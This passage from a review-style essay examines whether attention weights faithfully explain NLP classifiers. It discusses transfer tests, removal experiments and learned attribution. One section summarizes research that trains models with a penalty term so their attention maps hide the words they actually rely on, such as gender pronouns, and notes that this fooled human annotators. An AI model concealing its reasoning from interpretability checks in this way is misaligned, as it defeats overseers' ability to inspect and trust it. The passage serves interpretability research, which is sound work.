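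The disagreement is partly about where to take the weights from. These four studies don't refute the transfer that Zhao and colleagues found, because they mostly prune using signals from within one model, but they do show that it is risky to generalise from a single layer. A small model's attention may be a good guide when it is summed over all layers, even if the attention map from any single layer highlights a sink or the most recent tokens.

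## Whether weights that transfer explain the original model

Someone who learns that a model's attention weights also help other models may take this as a reason to trust its attention map. The argument has three steps:

1. The weights help a different model.
2. Therefore, they track information about the task.
3. Therefore, they show what the original model used.

Wiegreffe and Pinter take a good score by the token-level network to mean that the weights are "helpful and consistent, fulfilling a certain sense of explainability". Their diagnostic could be used to argue that weights that transfer explain the original model, though they don't put it this way.

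Attention weights from one model don't always help another, so each pair of models has to be checked. Frozen LSTM weights helped the token-level network, and text selected by a Llama draft model was useful to DeepSeek models. But the attention of some vision teacher models harmed their student models.

If transferred weights help another model, they probably carry information about the task, since arbitrary weights should not help. However, that information need not be in the highlighted words, because weights can also encode the label or mix tokens in a routine way. Comparisons with random words and tests on human readers make these possibilities less likely.

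### Two classifiers with one attention map

The last step, from the task to the original model, is the weakest. Suppose every review on a film site has a written verdict and a star rating, and the two always agree. Two equally accurate classifiers share an encoder and an attention layer but have different output layers. The word classifier responds only to sentiment words, and the rating classifier responds only to the number of stars.

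For the review "A brilliant film, 5 stars", the weights and the values of θ · hᵢ might be:

| Token | Attention weight | θ · hᵢ, word classifier | θ · hᵢ, rating classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.45 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0 | 4 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Both classifiers compute θ · c = 1.8 and give "positive" a probability of 0.86. If an experimenter replaces "brilliant" with "dreadful", which has a value of −4 in the word classifier, and keeps the weights the same, the word classifier's probability falls to 0.14 while the rating classifier's stays at 0.86. Someone who saw only the attention map could not have predicted which classifier would change its answer.

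A transfer test can't distinguish two classifiers that produce the same attention weights but reason differently. The result of a frozen-weight test depends on the weights, the texts, the labels and the network that receives the weights, all of which are the same for both classifiers. Selection transfer has the same limitation. A faithful explanation must be able to differ between models that reason differently, whereas a result that holds across such models describes the data they share.

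If the word classifier had put all its weight on "brilliant" and the rating classifier all its weight on "5", each set of weights would have shown what its model used. The weights would have depended on the model, but either set would probably have helped a new network, since both tokens predict the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of an explanation that is useful without being faithful. An imaginary system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users make better decisions because the highlighting shows them when to trust the system, but the highlighting does not reflect how the system reached its answer.

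They also advise against using correct labels to evaluate faithfulness, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well. The frozen-weight test is scored against correct labels. If a classifier wrongly labels a "terribly funny" film bad because of the word "terribly", a large weight on that word is faithful, but it could lead the network that receives it to the wrong label.

### The best case for the inference

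The two classifiers are artificial in that each puts a lot of weight on a token that its output layer ignores. Ordinary training tends to reduce such weight. By the earlier gradient formula, a token gains weight when θ · (hᵢ − c) favours the correct label. In the word classifier this quantity is 2.2 for "brilliant" and −1.8 for "5", so further training would move weight away from the rating, whereas in the rating classifier it would move weight towards the rating.

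A large weight after ordinary training is therefore some evidence that the output layer uses the hidden state at that position. If the weights also help a network that handles words separately, it is more likely that the word itself matters, and not only what the encoder stored at its position. The strength of this evidence depends on the text. If a hospital summary contains only a few words that reveal the diagnosis, an accurate model has little else to use, but if a review contains both a verdict and a rating, the weights are about equally likely to transfer whichever one the model used.

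Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. An output layer may be able to reach the same prediction from many different sets of attention weights, but the trained model still produces one particular set.

This is a good defence of plausible rationales, since either "brilliant" or "5" is a sensible reason to call the review positive, but it doesn't show which one the classifier used.

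### Exclusivity

Jain and Wallace require an explanation to be exclusive. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction in their example film review, so highlighting either is misleading.

That standard is too strict when evidence is redundant, because either of two words can be enough for a prediction. Jain and Wallace concede that several plausible explanations may exist and that some readers will be satisfied with a sufficient one, but they would still want the model to highlight all the plausible ones. They also acknowledge that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

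According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Jain and Wallace's test relies on the prediction assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation is then unfaithful if it changes while the input and output stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg say that Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions.

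Wiegreffe and Pinter found such pairs themselves. The table shows their best-scoring adversaries among those whose attention differed from the original by an average JSD of at least 0.4. The last column is the average difference in the predicted probability of "positive".

| Dataset | Original F1 | Adversary's F1 | JSD between weights | Difference in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 |
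| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 |

Under the model assumption, these results count against attention as a faithful explanation. But the word classifier and the rating classifier also agree on every ordinary review, even though one relies on the words and the other on the rating. Their predictions differ only on unusual reviews, where the words and the rating conflict. The adversaries may likewise process the texts differently from the original model, in which case their attention maps should differ too. Agreement on a test set is not enough to show whether the adversaries and the original model work the same way.

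Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without defending them. They expect every explanation method to fail in some cases. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, which requires tests on the original model.

### Removing weights from the original model

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed attention weights from trained classifiers and checked whether the decision changed. The classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics, or IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews into five or ten ratings. Some had two layers of attention, one over the words in each sentence and one over the sentences. Others had a single layer over all the words.

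In one test, researchers set a weight in the final attention layer to zero for each text, scaled up the others to sum to one, and reran the output layer with the hidden states unchanged. This standard is easier to meet than explaining the whole model, because the weights only have to reflect the importance of the attention layer's inputs.

In 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the most-attended sentence changed the decision of the recurrent models with attention over sentences, but removing a random sentence did not. In 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, neither removal changed it. The most-attended sentence still usually affected the output probabilities more than the random one, and most exceptions were texts where the two had similar weights.

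Serrano and Smith point out that redundancy is part of the reason, because several sentences may each show that a question is about sport. They therefore also removed items one at a time until the decision changed. They compared removing items in order of attention weight, gradient (how fast the model's confidence in its decision rises with each weight), and the product of the two.

In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to one. Redundancy cannot explain this difference, since both orders were tested on the same models and texts.

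The two classifiers suggest why gradients help. The attention weights on "brilliant" and "5" are equal in both, but the gradient also depends on how the output layer uses each hidden state. Ranking inputs by gradient would put "brilliant" first for the word classifier and "5" first for the rating classifier.

Attention did much better in models without an encoder, where it was about as good as the gradient or better. Models whose encoder mixed only neighbouring words also changed their decisions after fewer removals than models with recurrent encoders did. Both results fit the idea that recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many positions.

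### Tasks with one text and tasks with two

How much the weights matter may depend on the task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) compared learned weights with uniform and shuffled ones. The table shows the score with learned weights and how many points it fell with each of the other two. Scores are percent accuracy, except for translation, where they are BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

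| Task | Learned weights | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Sentiment, IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| English–German translation, Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

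Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning when the weights depend on a second text or on the translation so far, but not when the input is a single text. They argue that with a single text, attention works as a gate that scales each hidden state up or down.

The models' design explains much of the gap. In the sentence-pair model, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states. The second sentence affects only the weights, so with uniform weights the classifier has no information about it, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. The drop shows that the weights carry essential information, but not that the most heavily weighted words were the ones the model used. The weights in this design have to carry information about the label, as they do in a combinatorial shortcut.

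Annotators also judged whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. They said yes for 84% of IMDb reviews and 98.5% of bAbI questions. After the weights were shuffled, the model still got 84% of the IMDb reviews right but only 24% of the bAbI questions. The IMDb weights were thus usually plausible, even though the model could mostly do without them.

Shuffling the attention weights in several layers of BERT substantially lowered its accuracy on single texts as well, so the contrast between tasks with one text and tasks with two did not extend to transformers.

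### Training a model to hide what it uses

A model can also learn to keep its attention away from words it relies on. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, an earlier study than the one with teachers and students, chose a set of words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

−λ ln(1 − Σ aᵢ)

The sum covers only the chosen words. The penalty is zero when they have no attention weight and grows without limit as their total weight approaches one.

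The first task was to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, with gender words as the chosen set. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to encourage models to use gender. The second was to identify the person's gender, which the pronouns determined. In the third, each film-review sentence came with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the chosen set was the review sentence. The table shows results for λ = 0.1. For BERT, the attention figure is the largest share in any head that the researchers penalised.

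| Model and task | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: attention on the words | With penalty: accuracy | With penalty: attention on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, occupation | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| BiLSTM, gender | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.001% |
| BERT, occupation | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.1% | under 0.001% |
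| BiLSTM, sentiment | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |
| BERT, sentiment | 50.4% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 90.7% | under 0.01% |

The gender task is the clearest case. The BiLSTM could not have reached 100% accuracy without the pronouns, yet it gave them almost no attention weight. On the sentiment task, however, the penalty greatly reduced the BiLSTM's accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lacked the capacity to satisfy the penalty and stay accurate.

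The BiLSTM moved information about the pronouns to neighbouring positions. When the researchers set the remaining weight on the pronouns to zero, the model still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly. Tests that set attention weights to zero can therefore miss a word's influence, because the model can still get information about the word from other positions. A simpler model, with no encoder to move information, learned much larger embeddings for the pronouns, which offset their small weights. Its accuracy fell to about 50% when those weights were set to zero.

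Three graduate students looked at attention maps for the occupation task. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions from the model with ordinary attention and none from the penalised model, although both models were about 96% accurate.

A transfer test might well have missed the problem too. The penalised model still highlighted words such as "medicine", and a classifier can reach 93.3% accuracy on the biographies without gender words. So a second classifier could have done well with the highlighted words. Pruthi and colleagues did not test this.

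Developers don't normally train models to hide anything, so although the experiment shows that an attention map can't rule out hiding, it doesn't show how often hiding happens. But something similar can occur without a penalty, as in the beer reviews with planted articles.

The same study qualifies the conclusion that attention is a good explanation wherever the weights matter. In a sequence-reversal task, a model with uniform attention was 88.1% accurate, while a penalised model was 99.8% accurate with only 0.01% of its weight on the input token it had to copy. The penalised model's attention was useful even though nearly all its weight was on the wrong tokens. In some penalised models, the weight had moved one or two positions away.

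### Fitting attention to the effects of removal

In language models, researchers have begun to use removal to learn which attention weights are informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give every attention head a coefficient and score each part of the prompt by

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ Aₗₕ(s)

where Aₗₕ(s) is the weight that head h in layer l gives to part s, averaged over the generated tokens, and θₗₕ is the head's coefficient.

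The coefficients can reverse the ranking. Suppose one head gives 0.6 of its weight to "21" and 0.1 to "Chargers", while another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. The plain average is higher for "Chargers", at 0.40 against 0.35. If the heads have coefficients of 1 and 0.1, the score is 0.61 for "21" and 0.17 for "Chargers".

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients from 2,000 examples. They make 32 altered versions of each example, removing a random half of the tokens on average, and choose the coefficients whose scores best predict how the probability of the original answer changes. They remove a token by hiding it from every head in every layer, so its information cannot reach the answer through neighbouring tokens, as the hidden pronouns' information did in the BiLSTM.

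Random removal also handles some redundancy. If either of two words is enough for an answer and each is missing half the time, deleting one makes a difference when the other is also missing. Each word's average effect is therefore half the full effect. With three such words, it is a quarter.

The evaluation used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini to summarize documents and answer questions about them. It also tested whether the method could identify which parts of a small DeepSeek reasoning model's written reasoning influenced its answer. In all tests, the learned scores predicted the effects of removing text better than average attention or gradients did. They did about as well as methods that need at least 32 extra runs of the model for every new answer. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages also improved answers to questions that came with many irrelevant passages.

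Average attention did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues had earlier found that it worked well for some models and badly for others. So a rule for reading attention can be faithful for one model and fail for another. The coefficients carried over between datasets, since those learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. But they are specific to one language model, and the researchers did not try them on another. *Matryoshka attribution*, a 2026 paper, applies learned attribution to a model's internal components, such as attention heads, instead of the words in its prompt.

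### What a reader of an attention map can claim

Suppose an attention map for a film review gives "waste" a weight of 0.7. This means that the attention layer multiplied the hidden state at "waste" by 0.7, a larger weight than at any other position. Further tests are needed to establish whether that hidden state mostly carried information about "waste", whether the output layer responded to it, and whether another training run would have highlighted the same word.

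If the weights also help a second network more than uniform weights do, they contain information useful for the task. That information could be a hidden signal, so showing that the highlighted words themselves are informative requires another test, such as giving the words to people or to a classifier that never trained on the selections. If the words pass, it is reasonable to use the weights to shorten a text or to look for evidence in the data. The test would not show whether the original classifier relied on "waste" or on a star rating elsewhere in the review.

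The most direct test of whether the original model relied on "waste" is to remove the word from its input. If the probability of "negative" falls sharply, and much further than when other words are removed, this model's prediction for this review depended on the word. If the probability hardly changes, the model may still have used "waste" alongside other evidence, so the reader would have to remove words in combination before concluding that it was unimportant.
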